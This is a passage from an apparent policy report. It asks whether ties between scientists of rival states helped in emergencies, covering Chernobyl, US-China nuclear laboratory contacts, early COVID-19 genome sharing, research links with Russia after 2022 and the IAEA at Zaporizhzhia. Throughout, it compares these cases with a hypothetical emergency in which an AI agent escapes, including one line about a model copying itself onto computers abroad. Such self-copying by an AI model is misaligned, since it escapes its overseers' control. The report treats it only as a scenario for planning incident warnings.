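An earlier nuclear emergency did involve active opponents. At 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power plant in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet Union already had plenty of technical contacts in the nuclear field. It had belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) since 1957, and in 1973 it had signed an agreement with the United States on peaceful nuclear research. American and Soviet physicists also had a joint committee on the fundamental properties of matter. A year before the accident, the IAEA had published guidelines on what governments should tell each other if radioactive material crossed a border.

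None of this produced a warning. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres from Chernobyl. Swedish specialists worked out from the wind and the mixture of radioactive substances that a reactor somewhere in the Soviet Union was probably leaking. Swedish diplomats asked officials in Moscow, who said they knew of no accident. At nine that evening, more than two and a half days after the explosion, Soviet television broadcast a statement of a few sentences saying that a reactor at Chernobyl had been damaged.

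The next day, Soviet diplomats in Bonn and Stockholm asked foreign specialists for help putting out a fire in graphite, the material that surrounded the reactor's fuel. The contacts were therefore good enough for a technical question once the accident was no longer secret. Before that, nobody with the authority to warn other countries had wanted to, and a Soviet reactor engineer who telephoned a Swedish colleague on his own initiative would have taken an enormous personal risk.

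The Soviet government became much more open in the months after the Chernobyl accident. In early May it let the IAEA's head, Hans Blix, visit and fly over the plant. In late August a Soviet delegation led by the chemist Valery Legasov came to Vienna and spent days explaining the accident to foreign experts, who had expected to be told far less. By then the government had little to gain from hiding the accident, since much of Europe had measured the fallout.

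On 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which entered into force a month later. A state that has an accident likely to spread dangerous radiation abroad must immediately tell the countries that may be affected, either directly or through the IAEA, what happened, where and when. Each state must also name a contact point that is available at all hours. The IAEA's 1985 guidelines had not prompted anyone to alert other countries in April, but they gave diplomats a text that specialists had already debated, which partly explains how they wrote the convention so quickly.

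The convention still leaves the first decision to the country that had the accident. Its government has to judge that the radiation may matter abroad and then admit it. Notification is voluntary for nuclear weapons accidents. Specialists later added a common scale for rating how serious an event is.

In May 1989 the companies and state enterprises that run nuclear reactors met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose members send engineers to inspect each other's plants and share reports of things that went wrong. This gave Western and Soviet engineers regular access to each other's control rooms before the Cold War ended. The operators had a reason to cooperate apart from diplomacy, because another bad accident anywhere could turn the public against nuclear power everywhere.

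Chernobyl therefore suggests that cooperation results from emergencies at least as readily as it prepares states for them. Chernobyl also differs from the hypothetical emergency because the Swedes could detect a radioactive cloud by measuring the air, while State B has no way to measure intent.

### Los Alamos and the Chinese weapons scientists

The American relationship with China's nuclear scientists grew out of an acquaintance between two physicists, Ray Nix and Yang Fujia, who were in the same research group in Copenhagen in 1964. Nix went to work at Los Alamos, and Yang returned to Fudan University in Shanghai, where he had close ties to the Chinese weapons programme that few outsiders knew about. After Yang came to Los Alamos with a Chinese delegation in 1978, he spent sixteen years arranging visits in both directions, including Agnew's trip to Lop Nur.

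Both sides used these visits to learn about each other's weapons. Of the five Americans who toured Lop Nur and other weapons sites in 1990, three were associated with intelligence work, and the Chinese knew it. Yanliang Pan writes in the *Foreign Service Journal* (2026) that what the visitors learned about the rock and the depth of the tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese tests more precisely. Hecker thinks the Chinese were less interested in particular secrets than in how American laboratories trained people and organised research.

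In October 1994 Hecker took four colleagues to Mianyang, the centre of China's weapons programme. He found the Chinese scientists candid, even about the Tiananmen Square protests, and they told him they wanted to carry out a few more nuclear tests before China signed a complete ban. They didn't tell him about the test that China carried out at Lop Nur on 7 October, while Hu Side, the head of the weapons academy, was hosting the Americans at Mianyang. Everything Hecker heard may well have been true. But if a seismic station had detected something unusual that day and Washington had asked him to explain it, he could have reported only his good impression of his hosts.

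In China, Hecker wanted the laboratories to start with basic science and work up to weapon safety, as they had in Russia. The State Department limited them to preventing proliferation and controlling nuclear material. Officials from six agencies oversaw the programme because they worried about espionage and about China's possible links to nuclear and missile programmes in Pakistan and North Korea. Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. In June 1998 the two sides spent a week in Beijing showing Chinese officials how to combine locks, sensors and record-keeping into one system for protecting nuclear material. By then, Hecker says, Los Alamos had lost its close ties with the Chinese weapons scientists because of the extra supervision.

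### The Cox Report and what survived it

In 1999 a US House of Representatives committee led by Christopher Cox concluded that China had stolen design information about America's most advanced warheads. According to Brandt and Hecker (2023), in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*, the committee also alleged that China was using the laboratory programme as an intelligence tool. China's weapons scientists broke off contact with the American laboratories, and Congress and US agencies strongly discouraged such contact.

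The accusation had some basis. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained classified information by spying, but thought China had probably used it to guide its own designs rather than to copy American ones. The panel also urged the government to weigh the value of contacts between the laboratories, including for safety, before giving them up. Hecker, who had championed the programme, says Washington ignored this advice.

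Repairing the damage was hard. In 2004 Hu Side told Hecker that he wanted to resume work, but that General Qian Shaojun, who was in charge of Chinese weapons research, first required an American official to state in writing that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. Linton Brooks, the head of the US nuclear weapons agency, favoured resuming and could get the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". The Chinese wouldn't drop "beneficial" because the Cox Report had humiliated them personally. Even friends and relatives had come to believe that China's most honoured weapons scientists had stolen their results.

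Hecker and Hu remained on good terms, understood exactly what the other side needed, and each had access to senior officials, but they still couldn't get one word into a letter. This is discouraging for the second link because relations between the two governments were unusually good in those years.

Hecker and Hu still found a use for their acquaintance. Hecker travelled to North Korea every year from 2004 to 2010, a period that included its first two nuclear tests, and met Hu and his colleagues in Beijing after each trip. Hecker had seen North Korean facilities, and the Chinese could compare what he described with the early years of their own programme. Hecker believes that both governments got better assessments as a result, but concedes that his own assessments had "little impact" on American policy. Experts from rival states pooled what they knew about a common danger and took each other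 seriously, so the first three links held fairly well, but the fourth did not.

Civilian work recovered faster than contact between weapons scientists. Before the 2008 Olympics, American and Chinese specialists improved security at 11 facilities that held about seven million curies of radioactive material near the venues, and removed thousands of other radioactive sources from 13 sites. No terrorist attack came, and nobody knows whether this work prevented one. But it reduced the risk whether or not the two governments trusted each other, as did the training that the United States had helped to give reactor regulators and material accountants since the 1980s. Pan points out that Chinese specialists who spent months or years at American institutions took senior posts when they returned home.

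China's weapons laboratories had also been working with Russia's since 1992, and never stopped. In June 2020 the Chinese academy sent medical supplies to the two Russian weapons cities, with a letter about their long friendship. The scientists stayed in touch because their governments never gave them a reason to end the cooperation.

### A building outside Beijing

The most tangible result of American and Chinese cooperation is a training centre in Beijing's Fangshan district. At the first Nuclear Security Summit in 2010, China promised to build the centre. Presidents Obama and Hu Jintao agreed in January 2011 to build it jointly, and it opened in March 2016. Guards, inspectors and customs officers from across the Asia-Pacific go there to learn to test equipment, detect intruders and stop smuggling. Thorpe (2026), writing for NTI, thinks it would be exceedingly difficult for the two countries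 to build anything similar today.

In the same years Stanford University ran a programme with Chinese nuclear experts that resembled what Hecker had hoped for in the 1990s. From 2014 to 2016 the participants analysed how to protect against nuclear terrorism. The Americans and Chinese then worked through imaginary attacks with radioactive material in joint exercises, and from 2018 they concentrated on North Korea. To avoid passing on sensitive technology, they discussed what a security system should be able to do, but not how to build one. Unlike most of the other contacts, the exercises gave people practice at thinking through an emergency together, although the emergencies were terrorist attacks in which neither government was a suspect.

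The organisers brought in students and younger professionals because many of the people who had met in the 1980s and 1990s were retiring. This became harder after 2013, when China severely restricted foreign travel by its participants and most of the meetings had to take place there. COVID-19 stopped the programme in early 2020.

By then official cooperation was shrinking too. In 2018 the United States heavily restricted civilian nuclear exports to China, citing theft and possible military use. It was also becoming warier of other joint research. Hecker wrote in July 2026 that military and technical cooperation on nuclear matters was "essentially nonexistent" and that even Track 2 talks were limited.

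One of the remaining Track 2 dialogues brought American and Chinese experts together on 28 and 29 July at the training centre in Fangshan, which had opened ten years earlier. NTI (2026) organised the meeting with a Chinese arms control association and the state body that runs the centre. The group has met several times since 2018. This time the participants discussed new types of reactor, wartime attacks on nuclear facilities and the use of AI in nuclear security. They agreed that people must stay involved in every decision that AI supports at a nuclear site, and that such sites should always be off limits to military strikes.

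They also discussed how attackers could use AI in cyberattacks to damage critical systems. Such an attack on a Chinese or American reactor would be much like the invented emergency, and some of the participants would know whom to ask about it. Because a Chinese state body helped host the meeting, a question might even reach an official quickly. But the conclusions that NTI and Thorpe report are about principles and future cooperation, and they include no procedure for either side to warn the other of an attack under way.

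## Did scientists' networks help in the first weeks of COVID-19?

When a new virus began to spread in the Chinese city of Wuhan in late 2019, Chinese virologists had been working with American, British and Australian colleagues for years. The heads of the American and Chinese disease control agencies could phone each other, and both countries belonged to the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency. The American and Chinese governments were also in a trade war. The outbreak is therefore a test case for ties between rivals that were still in use when an emergency began.

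News could leave China by three routes: between individual scientists, between the two agencies, and through the WHO.

| Date | Between scientists | Between agencies | Through the WHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | | | The WHO sees a news report and asks its Beijing office to make enquiries |
| 3 January 2020 | Zhang Yongzhen in Shanghai receives a patient's sample | The head of China's agency tells his American counterpart about the outbreak | Chinese officials give the WHO details of 44 cases |
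| 4–6 January | Zhang works out the virus's genome | The Americans twice offer to send experts | The WHO alerts all governments |
| 11 January | Edward Holmes in Sydney publishes Zhang's genome | | China sends the WHO its own genomes |
| 12 January | Shanghai authorities order Zhang's laboratory to close | | |
| 20–21 January | | | WHO staff visit Wuhan |
| 27 January | | The Americans repeat their offer | |
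| 30 January | | | The WHO declares an international emergency |
| 16–24 February | | | A WHO mission that includes two Americans works in China |

The Chinese government restricted all three. On 1 January police in Wuhan announced that they had dealt with eight people for "spreading rumors" about the disease. Two days later the National Health Commission, China's top medical authority, reportedly ordered institutions not to publish anything about the disease, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*.

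### How the genome got out

Zhang, a virologist at Fudan University, and Holmes, of the University of Sydney, had been looking for new animal viruses together since 2012. Zhang's team collected samples, and Holmes visited once or twice a year to help analyse them. By the early hours of 5 January, Zhang had the genome of the Wuhan virus. It closely resembled the virus that causes SARS, which had killed 774 people in 2002 and 2003. He warned the health ministry that day that people should take precautions. He also submitted the genome to GenBank, a public database in the United States where entries take time to appear.

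Any laboratory with the genome could design a test for the virus. The order banned publication but not the submission of a paper, so Zhang and Holmes sent one to the journal *Nature* on 7 January. Holmes and Jeremy Farrar, who ran the British medical charity the Wellcome Trust, then agreed to press their Chinese contacts and threaten to go public.

On the morning of 11 January, Holmes reached Zhang on a plane about to leave Shanghai. Zhang told TIME that he asked for one minute to think and then agreed to release the genome. Holmes didn't have it, so a colleague of Zhang's emailed it to him, and Andrew Rambaut, a biologist in Edinburgh, posted it on his own website. Holmes had received the file 52 minutes earlier and hadn't yet checked that it was a coronavirus genome.

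Holmes acted on Zhang's message before checking it, which shows trust during a crisis. But trust was easy in this case, because Zhang had nothing to gain from a false genome and other virologists could soon test it.

The genome was useful at once. Scientists in Thailand had found a new coronavirus in a traveller from Wuhan but had no Chinese sequence to compare it with until the genome was published. Thailand confirmed the first case outside China on 13 January, and the WHO published a test protocol the same day.

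A friendship between scientists got the genome published despite the order, but only after a delay. Associated Press reporters found that China withheld the genome for more than a week after three state laboratories had decoded it (*China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak*, Los Angeles Times, 2020). They blamed tight control of information and competition between Chinese institutions. Chinese officials said they had wanted to prevent an accidental release of the virus and to make sure the laboratories' results agreed.

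Literary Hub's *How Virologists in China Worked to Warn the World About COVID-19* gives a more sympathetic account. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had a nearly complete genome by 2 January but held it back, partly because the first published SARS genome had contained mistakes. China's disease agency submitted sequences to GISAID, an international database, late on 9 January. The Congressional Research Service dates that agency's release to 11 January, after Holmes's. If the state laboratories were about to publish anyway, Holmes and Zhang may have gained only a day or two.

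Zhang appears to have been punished for it. His laboratory received an order on 12 January to close for "rectification" and shut temporarily the next day. The South China Morning Post reported that the authorities gave no reason. Other Chinese scientists with information could infer that sharing it might get them punished too, much as Soviet delegates to Pugwash knew what their government would tolerate.

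A second private warning concerned how the virus spread. On 16 January, *The Lancet* sent Thijs Kuiken, a pathologist in the Netherlands, an unpublished paper to review. It described a family from Shenzhen who had visited Wuhan without going near the market where many early patients had worked or shopped. Five of the travellers caught the virus, and so did a relative who had stayed at home. Kuiken was supposed to keep the paper confidential, but on 18 January he told Farrar about it. Farrar alerted a colleague at the WHO, who began to take person-to-person spread into account in the organisation's discussions. China publicly confirmed such spread on 20 January, so this warning also gained about two days.

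Friends can pass on reassurance as easily as warnings. On New Year's Eve Farrar had messaged George Gao, an old friend who led the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention. Gao phoned back about the pneumonia cases and said that they weren't SARS. On 3 January Farrar told colleagues that there was nothing for Wellcome to do at the moment. Gao was right that this was a different virus, but it was closely related to the SARS virus, and Farrar later wondered how Gao could have been so sure so early.

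### What the two directors told each other

Gao also spoke to Robert Redfield, director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Redfield later told senators that the two agencies had been in touch "at a scientific level" as early as 2 January, according to the South China Morning Post's *US CDC had ‘very good interaction’ with China after coronavirus outbreak*. Gao told Redfield about the outbreak on 3 January, and Redfield called Alex Azar, the US health secretary, who reportedly had his chief of staff notify the White House.

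The tie had worked within hours, as its supporters would hope. On 4 January, Redfield offered by email to send American specialists, and he repeated the offer in a formal letter on the 6th. Azar later said the team would have tried to find out how easily the virus spread and whether people without symptoms could pass it on.

No CDC team went. Neither government has disclosed Gao's reply, but he probably couldn't have accepted on his own authority, since his agency wasn't even allowed to alert the Chinese public. Azar repeated the offer on 27 January to Ma Xiaowei, the head of the National Health Commission, and still no team went, so knowing Gao better would not have changed the outcome.

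Gao seems to have told Redfield more than the Chinese government was telling anyone else. In a call on 8 January, Gao acknowledged that the virus was probably contagious and became emotional, according to two people who knew Redfield's version of the call. According to a story in the Deccan Herald, politics constrained both men and neither raised a public alarm.

If that account is accurate, the American response was slow too. On 6 January the CDC had advised travellers to Wuhan to avoid animals and sick people. It began screening passengers from Wuhan at three airports on 17 January, and Azar first briefed President Trump the next day. The CDC didn't raise its alert level until 22 January, two weeks after the call. On 24 January, nearly three weeks after Redfield's offer, Trump publicly thanked Xi Jinping for China's "transparency". So a Chinese official frankly warned an official of a rival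 state, and the third of the four links may well have held, but the fourth was weak in both capitals.

### The American staff in Beijing

The CDC had cut its Beijing office before the outbreak. From figures that the agency supplied, Greenberg (2020), in *Under Donald Trump, key CDC US staff in China fell to 0*, worked out how many people were left by December 2019:

| | Before the cuts | December 2019 |
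|---|---|---|
| All CDC staff in China | 8 Americans, 39 Chinese | 3 Americans, 11 Chinese |
| Programme for detecting new outbreaks | 4 Americans, 10 Chinese | 0 Americans, 5 Chinese |

An American epidemiologist who had worked inside China's disease agency also left in July 2019, according to Dawn's *Trump administration axed CDC expert job in China months before coronavirus outbreak*. One reason for the cuts was a loss of funding. Congress had paid for much of the outbreak work after the 2014 Ebola epidemic, but that money ran out in 2019 and the White House didn't ask to replace it.

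Nobody has shown that the missing staff would have made a difference. Tom Frieden, a former CDC director, told Greenberg that they might have brought critical information to Washington sooner. But Wuhan's health authorities officially alerted Beijing only on 31 December, the same day that the WHO learned of the outbreak from the internet. An American in Beijing could have heard earlier only through gossip. That might have been possible, because screenshots that Holmes collected suggest that a genomics company had told Gao's agency about the virus by 28 December.

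The staff might have helped more in January, when Chinese doctors suspected that the virus was contagious and their government wasn't saying so. But Redfield apparently heard of this suspicion on 8 January from Gao himself, the head of the Chinese agency. If Gao's warning didn't change American advice to travellers, one from a junior colleague probably wouldn't have either.

### The legal route

China and 195 other countries are parties to the International Health Regulations, which require them to share information. A government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be an international health emergency. It must also answer within 24 hours if the WHO asks about a rumour.

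The WHO learned about the outbreak in Wuhan from public reports. On 31 December its staff saw a machine translation of a Chinese news story on ProMED, a volunteer-run email service for reporting outbreaks. Taiwan's disease agency wrote to ask about the same reports, and the WHO's Beijing office noticed a public bulletin from Wuhan. The WHO asked China for information on 1 January and received a briefing on 3 January.

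After that the information became less useful. Wuhan reported 59 cases on 5 January, cut the figure to 41 on 11 January and announced no new ones until 17 January. City and provincial political meetings took up most of that time. In recordings that the Associated Press obtained, the WHO's representative in China complained that officials were sharing news "15 minutes before it appears" on state television. The WHO had no power to compel a government, so it praised China in public, apparently hoping to get more information. The outbreak grew at least a hundredfold between 2 and 30 January.

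It is debatable whether China broke the rules. WHO officials complained that China was technically meeting its obligations, while the Congressional Research Service doubts that China notified the WHO on its own initiative, as the regulations require. Governments have 24 hours to notify the WHO, counted from when they have assessed the event, so a slow assessment delays the deadline. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the world's handling of COVID-19, called some of the requirements "too vague" in *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021).

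In Beijing on 28 January, the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, got Xi to agree to an expert mission, which began 19 days later. One scientist from the CDC and another from the National Institutes of Health took part, so the WHO eventually got Americans into China after Redfield's direct offers had failed.

By then the warning was public, but most governments still didn't act on it. The panel called February 2020 a lost month. But Thailand had activated its emergency centre by 4 January, and Vietnam and Singapore were organising their responses before confirming a case. The panel noted that most of the early responders had been through SARS or a similar outbreak. They had the same public reports as everyone else, and their experience seems to have mattered more than their contacts in China.

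### Seventy years of flu samples

For influenza, specialists don't need to rely on a friend's courage to get a virus out of a country. The WHO set up an international surveillance system in 1952, because flu viruses keep changing and last year's vaccine may not work against this year's strains. More than 150 laboratories in about 130 countries now take part, and they follow the same steps every year:

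1. National influenza centres collect samples from patients and identify the viruses in them.
2. They send a selection, including anything unusual, to a few collaborating centres. One is at the CDC in Atlanta and another is at Gao's former agency in Beijing.
3. The collaborating centres sequence the viruses and test whether antibodies against the current vaccine strains still recognise them.
4. Experts meet in February to recommend strains for the northern hemisphere's next vaccine and in September for the southern hemisphere's. Manufacturers need the six to eight months that follow, according to the CDC.

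At the same meetings, the experts review bird flu and other animal strains and decide whether to prepare vaccine viruses against them in case of a pandemic (WHO 2026). American and Chinese specialists therefore examine the same evidence in the same terms twice a year.

The system nearly broke down over who benefited from it. In early 2007 Indonesia, which had more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country, stopped sending samples. An Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian virus. Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that poor countries gave their viruses away and then couldn't afford the vaccines, a complaint that long acquaintance between laboratories did not address.

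Governments took four years to agree on the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of 2011, under which countries are supposed to share flu viruses that could cause a pandemic. In return, companies that use the system help pay for it and sign contracts promising benefits, such as a share of any pandemic vaccine for the WHO to distribute. The framework covers only influenza, so it didn't apply to the coronavirus.

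China's handling of another bird flu, H7N9, shows how well the arrangement could work. On 31 March 2013 China reported three people with the virus, which nobody had found in humans before, and its scientists posted the genomes the same day. Laboratories abroad had samples within about two weeks. The first patient fell ill in February, so China took about as long to get from first illness to published genome as it did with COVID-19. But it reported H7N9 about two days after its scientists identified the virus, while in 2020 nine days passed between the Wuhan institute's genome and Holmes's post.

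Gao was a senior figure at the same agency in both years, and many of his foreign contacts were the same, so personal ties can't explain much of the difference, but the rules might. A footnote in the Independent Panel's main report, *COVID-19*, lists four diseases that automatically count as possible international emergencies, including SARS and new types of human influenza. Once Chinese officials had identified H7N9 as a new human influenza, they knew what to do. A new coronavirus that wasn't SARS was not on the list, so they had to decide how serious it was.

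Another possible reason is that H7N9 rarely passed between people, so announcing it was less damaging to the government than admitting that a contagious disease was spreading before the New Year holiday. The habit of sharing may also have weakened. By 2018, American officials were complaining that China had withheld samples of newer H7N9 viruses for more than a year.

The United States formally left the WHO on 22 January 2026, withdrawing more than $680 million a year in funding, according to CIDRAP's *WHO updates all 3 viral strains*. A month later, CDC scientists still joined the strain meeting in Istanbul by video. The US health department said the scientists would provide expertise and share data, and that this didn't change its position on withdrawal, as quoted in Michigan Public's *Despite U.S. pull out from WHO, reps were (virtually) at the table* (2026).

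The flow of samples to the collaborating centres slowed in late 2025, and WHO officials wouldn't say by how much. By February they called it a slight dip and said shipments had resumed. In September the WHO selected strains for 2027 on schedule. The routine has so far continued without US membership, which is good evidence for the second link. It helps that American manufacturers need the same information as manufacturers elsewhere.

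### A duty to share or a friend to call

A standing duty to share has a large advantage over a friendship because the official who shares is following instructions. The Chinese scientists who posted the H7N9 genomes in 2013 were doing their jobs, but Zhang had to decide in a minute on a runway whether to defy his government. Few people will do that, and an emergency plan can't assume that one of them will have the crucial sample.

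But a duty works well only for events its drafters foresaw, and a government that wants to delay can usually find a reason. Zhang could ignore whether the Wuhan outbreak met a legal definition. Holmes knew the genome existed because he had worked on the paper, and he would not have learned of it through any official channel.

Legal duties and personal contacts can reinforce each other. If the law had clearly required China to publish the genome of any new respiratory virus within a day, Holmes could have asked Zhang to follow a rule instead of breaking one. An agreement on AI incidents could likewise name specific triggers, such as a model copying itself onto computers abroad. In the hypothetical emergency, State A's engineers would know at four in the morning that they had to call, without waiting for a minister to decide whether the escape was serious.

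### The quarrel over where the virus came from

The pandemic damaged the ties themselves. Nobody has settled whether the virus reached people from animals or through a laboratory accident, and the scientists best placed to find out were often those who had worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In April 2020 the US National Institutes of Health cancelled a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, an American group that had studied bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan institute. In 2023 the US government barred the Wuhan institute from receiving American funding for ten years.

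ABC News' *Takeaways from AP report on how the search for the coronavirus origins* reports that the Chinese government froze meaningful work on the virus's origins in the first weeks of the outbreak, amid political and scientific infighting. This happened before Trump began to blame a Chinese laboratory, so American accusations weren't the only reason the search stalled, though they can only have made Beijing less willing to reopen it.

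Earlier cooperation put scientists on both sides in an awkward position. An American who had worked with the Wuhan laboratory knew more about it than most, but critics could call any defence of it self-interested. A Chinese scientist who shared early records might be giving evidence to people who wanted to blame China. State A's engineers would face a similar problem. Whoever explains the escaped agent to State B is likely to be a witness in the later investigation, so their company's lawyers may well tell them not to call.

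## Which scientific ties with Russia survived the 2022 invasion of Ukraine?

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 put scientific ties under much greater strain than the pandemic had. Western governments imposed sanctions on Russia and armed Ukraine while Western scientists still had joint projects with Russian colleagues, some decades old. The fate of those projects is a severe test of the second link, whether ties survive political strain.

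A few scientific ties with Russia carried on much as before, others shrank, and some ended within a week of the invasion. The day after it, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ended its partnership with Skoltech, a university outside Moscow that it had helped to found in 2011, and Germany's main research organisations recommended freezing cooperation with Russian state institutions. German astronomers then switched off the X-ray telescope they had put aboard a Russian satellite. The European Commission suspended Russian public bodies from its research programmes, and in June the White House began winding down American government projects with Russia. Sanctions hit science and higher education faster and harder than many other parts of Russian life, according to a policy paper from T-invariant (2026).

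| Outcome | Tie | What happened from 2022 | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended | MIT and Skoltech | MIT withdrew on 25 February 2022 | Not revived |
| Ended | ExoMars, a European–Russian mission to land a rover on Mars | Europe suspended it in March 2022 and ended it in July | Europe plans to launch the rover in 2028 without Russia |
| Ended | CERN and Russia | CERN restricted cooperation in March 2022 | The agreement expired on 30 November 2024 |
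| Shrank | German and Russian state research institutions | Germany froze official cooperation in February 2022 | Individual scientists may still work together |
| Shrank | CERN and the Dubna institute | Joint committees and conferences stopped in March 2022 | The agreement is in force, and so are the restrictions |
| Shrank | Arctic Council working groups | The seven other members paused work with Russia in March 2022 | Official meetings resumed online in February 2024 |
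| Continued | ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France | Russia kept delivering parts | Russia remains one of the seven members |
| Continued | International Space Station | The two space agencies agreed in July 2022 to exchange seats on their spacecraft | Crew exchanges continued into 2026 |

### Two agreements at one laboratory

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, first made a formal agreement with Moscow in 1967, and cooperation continued after the Soviet invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan. Before 2022, about 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked there, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine*. In December 2023, CERN announced that it would let the agreement with Russia expire (CERN, 2023). Russia's foreign ministry called this "politically motivated and absolutely unacceptable", according to World Nuclear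 News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* (2024).

The decision affected fewer than 500 people. About 90 Russians had moved to laboratories elsewhere and could continue their work, according to The Moscow Times (2024). Several hundred more were unaffected because they belonged to the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, north of Moscow. The institute is an international organisation with 16 member states and its own agreement with CERN, which CERN's governing council decided not to end. Physicists employed there could therefore keep working at CERN after November 2024, unlike colleagues doing the same research at a Moscow university.

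Physicists at CERN and the Dubna institute (JINR) kept their shared data, but the people who run the two institutes stopped meeting regularly, and that contact might matter most in a crisis. In March 2022 CERN barred its scientists from Dubna's councils and committees, and Dubna's scientists from its own. Each institute also lost its observer status at the other, and the two cancelled their joint conferences, according to Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024). CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR*, a page for visiting researchers, confirms that these measures remain in place.

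### How much joint publishing fell

Joint papers give a rough measure of ordinary collaboration. Americans co-authored 10.1% of Russia's research output in 2021 and 6.7% in 2023, while the German share fell from 10% to 5.4%, according to Times Higher Education's *Russian research 'increasingly isolated' amid Ukraine war* (2024). China overtook both countries to become Russia's most frequent partner in 2023, largely because Western ties had shrunk, according to Science|Business' *China becomes Russia's biggest collaborator after war decimates science ties*.

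Zhang, Cao and colleagues dispute in *Is collaboration with Russia really declining?* (2024) that Russian science has become isolated. They agree that Russians wrote about half as many papers with foreigners in the first half of 2024 as they had two years earlier. But Russians were publishing far fewer papers of any kind, and the share with a foreign co-author had held fairly steady, except in fields close to security policy and in work at CERN. Part of the decline has domestic causes. In a blog post for LSE (2024), the same researchers date the fall in Russian output to 2019 and note that a programme promoting foreign collaboration had been replaced by one with different priorities.

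Both accounts can be right, because Chinese and Indian co-authors replaced some of the Western ones. Those collaborations keep Russian science connected to the world, but they help little in a crisis between Russia and the West.

In *Frontlines and faultlines*, Yang Ding (2026) used OpenAlex, an open index of research, to follow scientists who had published in Russia before 2014 and gave only Russian addresses afterwards. Western and Northern Europe accounted for 40.65% of their foreign collaboration in 2013, 34.99% in 2021 and 29.99% in 2023. The war accelerated an existing decline in that share, from about 0.7 percentage points a year before the invasion to 2.5 points a year after it. Countries in East and South-East Asia, mainly China, more than doubled their share between 2013 and 2023, from 5.46% to 12.62%.

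One study seems to contradict the others. Hladchenko (2026), in *Evolution of bilateral and multilateral collaboration of EU-14 countries across disciplines, 2010–2024*, also used OpenAlex and found that nine EU countries' rates of joint work with Russia were largely stable from 2021 to 2024. In physics papers involving three or more countries, Russia's presence fell only from 16.9% to 14.8%, and in medicine it rose slightly. A German–Russian paper counts for both countries, so a sharp drop in the Russian figures should also appear in the German ones. The difference may be due to Hladchenko's method, which models change over time as a straight line and can smooth over a sudden break, and to the data, which exclude uncited papers.

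Published papers are also a poor measure of who is still in touch, since a paper published in 2023 may report work from 2020. Conference participation changes faster. *Russian researchers disappear from academic conferences as isolation bites* (Science|Business, 2023) reports that, at the conferences it covers, Russians presented 1,023 papers in 2022 and 106 in the part of 2023 for which there were figures. Far fewer Russians were meeting Western colleagues in person, partly because visas and fees had become harder to arrange and partly because Russian universities had stopped rewarding conference papers.

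### What the survivors have in common

A treaty may help a tie last. The ITER agreement barred members from leaving for the first ten years and has no procedure for expelling one. The Christian Science Monitor's *Russian scientists* reported that people worried in early 2022 that Russia couldn't ship its parts, but a huge Russian magnet coil reached the site in France a year later. A treaty did not protect inspections under New START, which let American and Russian inspectors visit each other's nuclear bases. Russia refused to let the inspections resume in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty the following February. The Arctic Council has no founding treaty, yet its working groups partly recovered.

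The details of an agreement seem to matter more than its legal status. CERN's agreements normally run for five years, so its member states could end cooperation with Russia by declining to renew, without breaking any promise. ITER's members had no similar opportunity to end cooperation.

Dependence on shared hardware does not seem enough to explain which ties survived. Russian engines help to keep the space station in orbit, and American solar panels supply much of its power. Early in the war the head of Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, threatened to suspend its part in the station until the West lifted sanctions, according to BusinessWorld, but Russia stayed. ExoMars depended on shared hardware at least as much. Russia was to provide the rocket, the landing platform and the heaters to keep the rover working through freezing nights. Europe gave all of this up six months before the planned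 launch and accepted a delay of about six years.

Danger to life may explain why cooperation continued on the station but not on ExoMars, since the station had people aboard and stopping ExoMars endangered nobody. It doesn't explain why cooperation continued on ITER, which is still under construction. Nor was it enough to keep American and Russian laboratories working together on securing nuclear material. That work had largely ended before 2022, even though a theft could kill a great many people.

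The host country's neutrality is an even worse explanation of which ties survived. CERN, which has its headquarters in Switzerland, cut off Russian institutes. ITER kept Russia in, even though it is in France, a NATO member that was arming Ukraine.

The best explanation for which ties survived is how much ending them would have harmed whoever had to make the decision, especially if the harm would have been immediate and there was no substitute. Neither space agency could abandon the station without endangering its own crew, but CERN could run its experiments without Russian institutes, and MIT could do without Skoltech. This explanation is tentative, because many others could fit so few cases. If it is right, the workshops, exchanges and joint standards that people usually propose as preparation for a crisis may not survive one. They are easy to start, but a government under pressure to respond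 to an invasion can end them in a day with almost no harm to itself.

### The agency at the Zaporizhzhia plant

The clearest case of a technical tie that helped in the war's emergencies is at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in southern Ukraine. Russian forces seized the plant, Europe's largest, in March 2022. Its six reactors no longer generate electricity, but their fuel still needs cooling, and the cooling pumps need outside power. When the last power line fails, the plant relies on diesel generators. If those stopped for long enough, the fuel could overheat and melt.

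The IAEA has kept experts at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant since September 2022. They talk to its Russian-appointed managers and report to headquarters in Vienna. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, deals with the Ukrainian government and with Russian officials, including the head of Rosatom, the state nuclear company. When fighting cuts a power line, the agency asks both sides to stop firing around the damage while engineers repair it. The two armies don't have to speak to each other, and the agency can send a team to watch the work.

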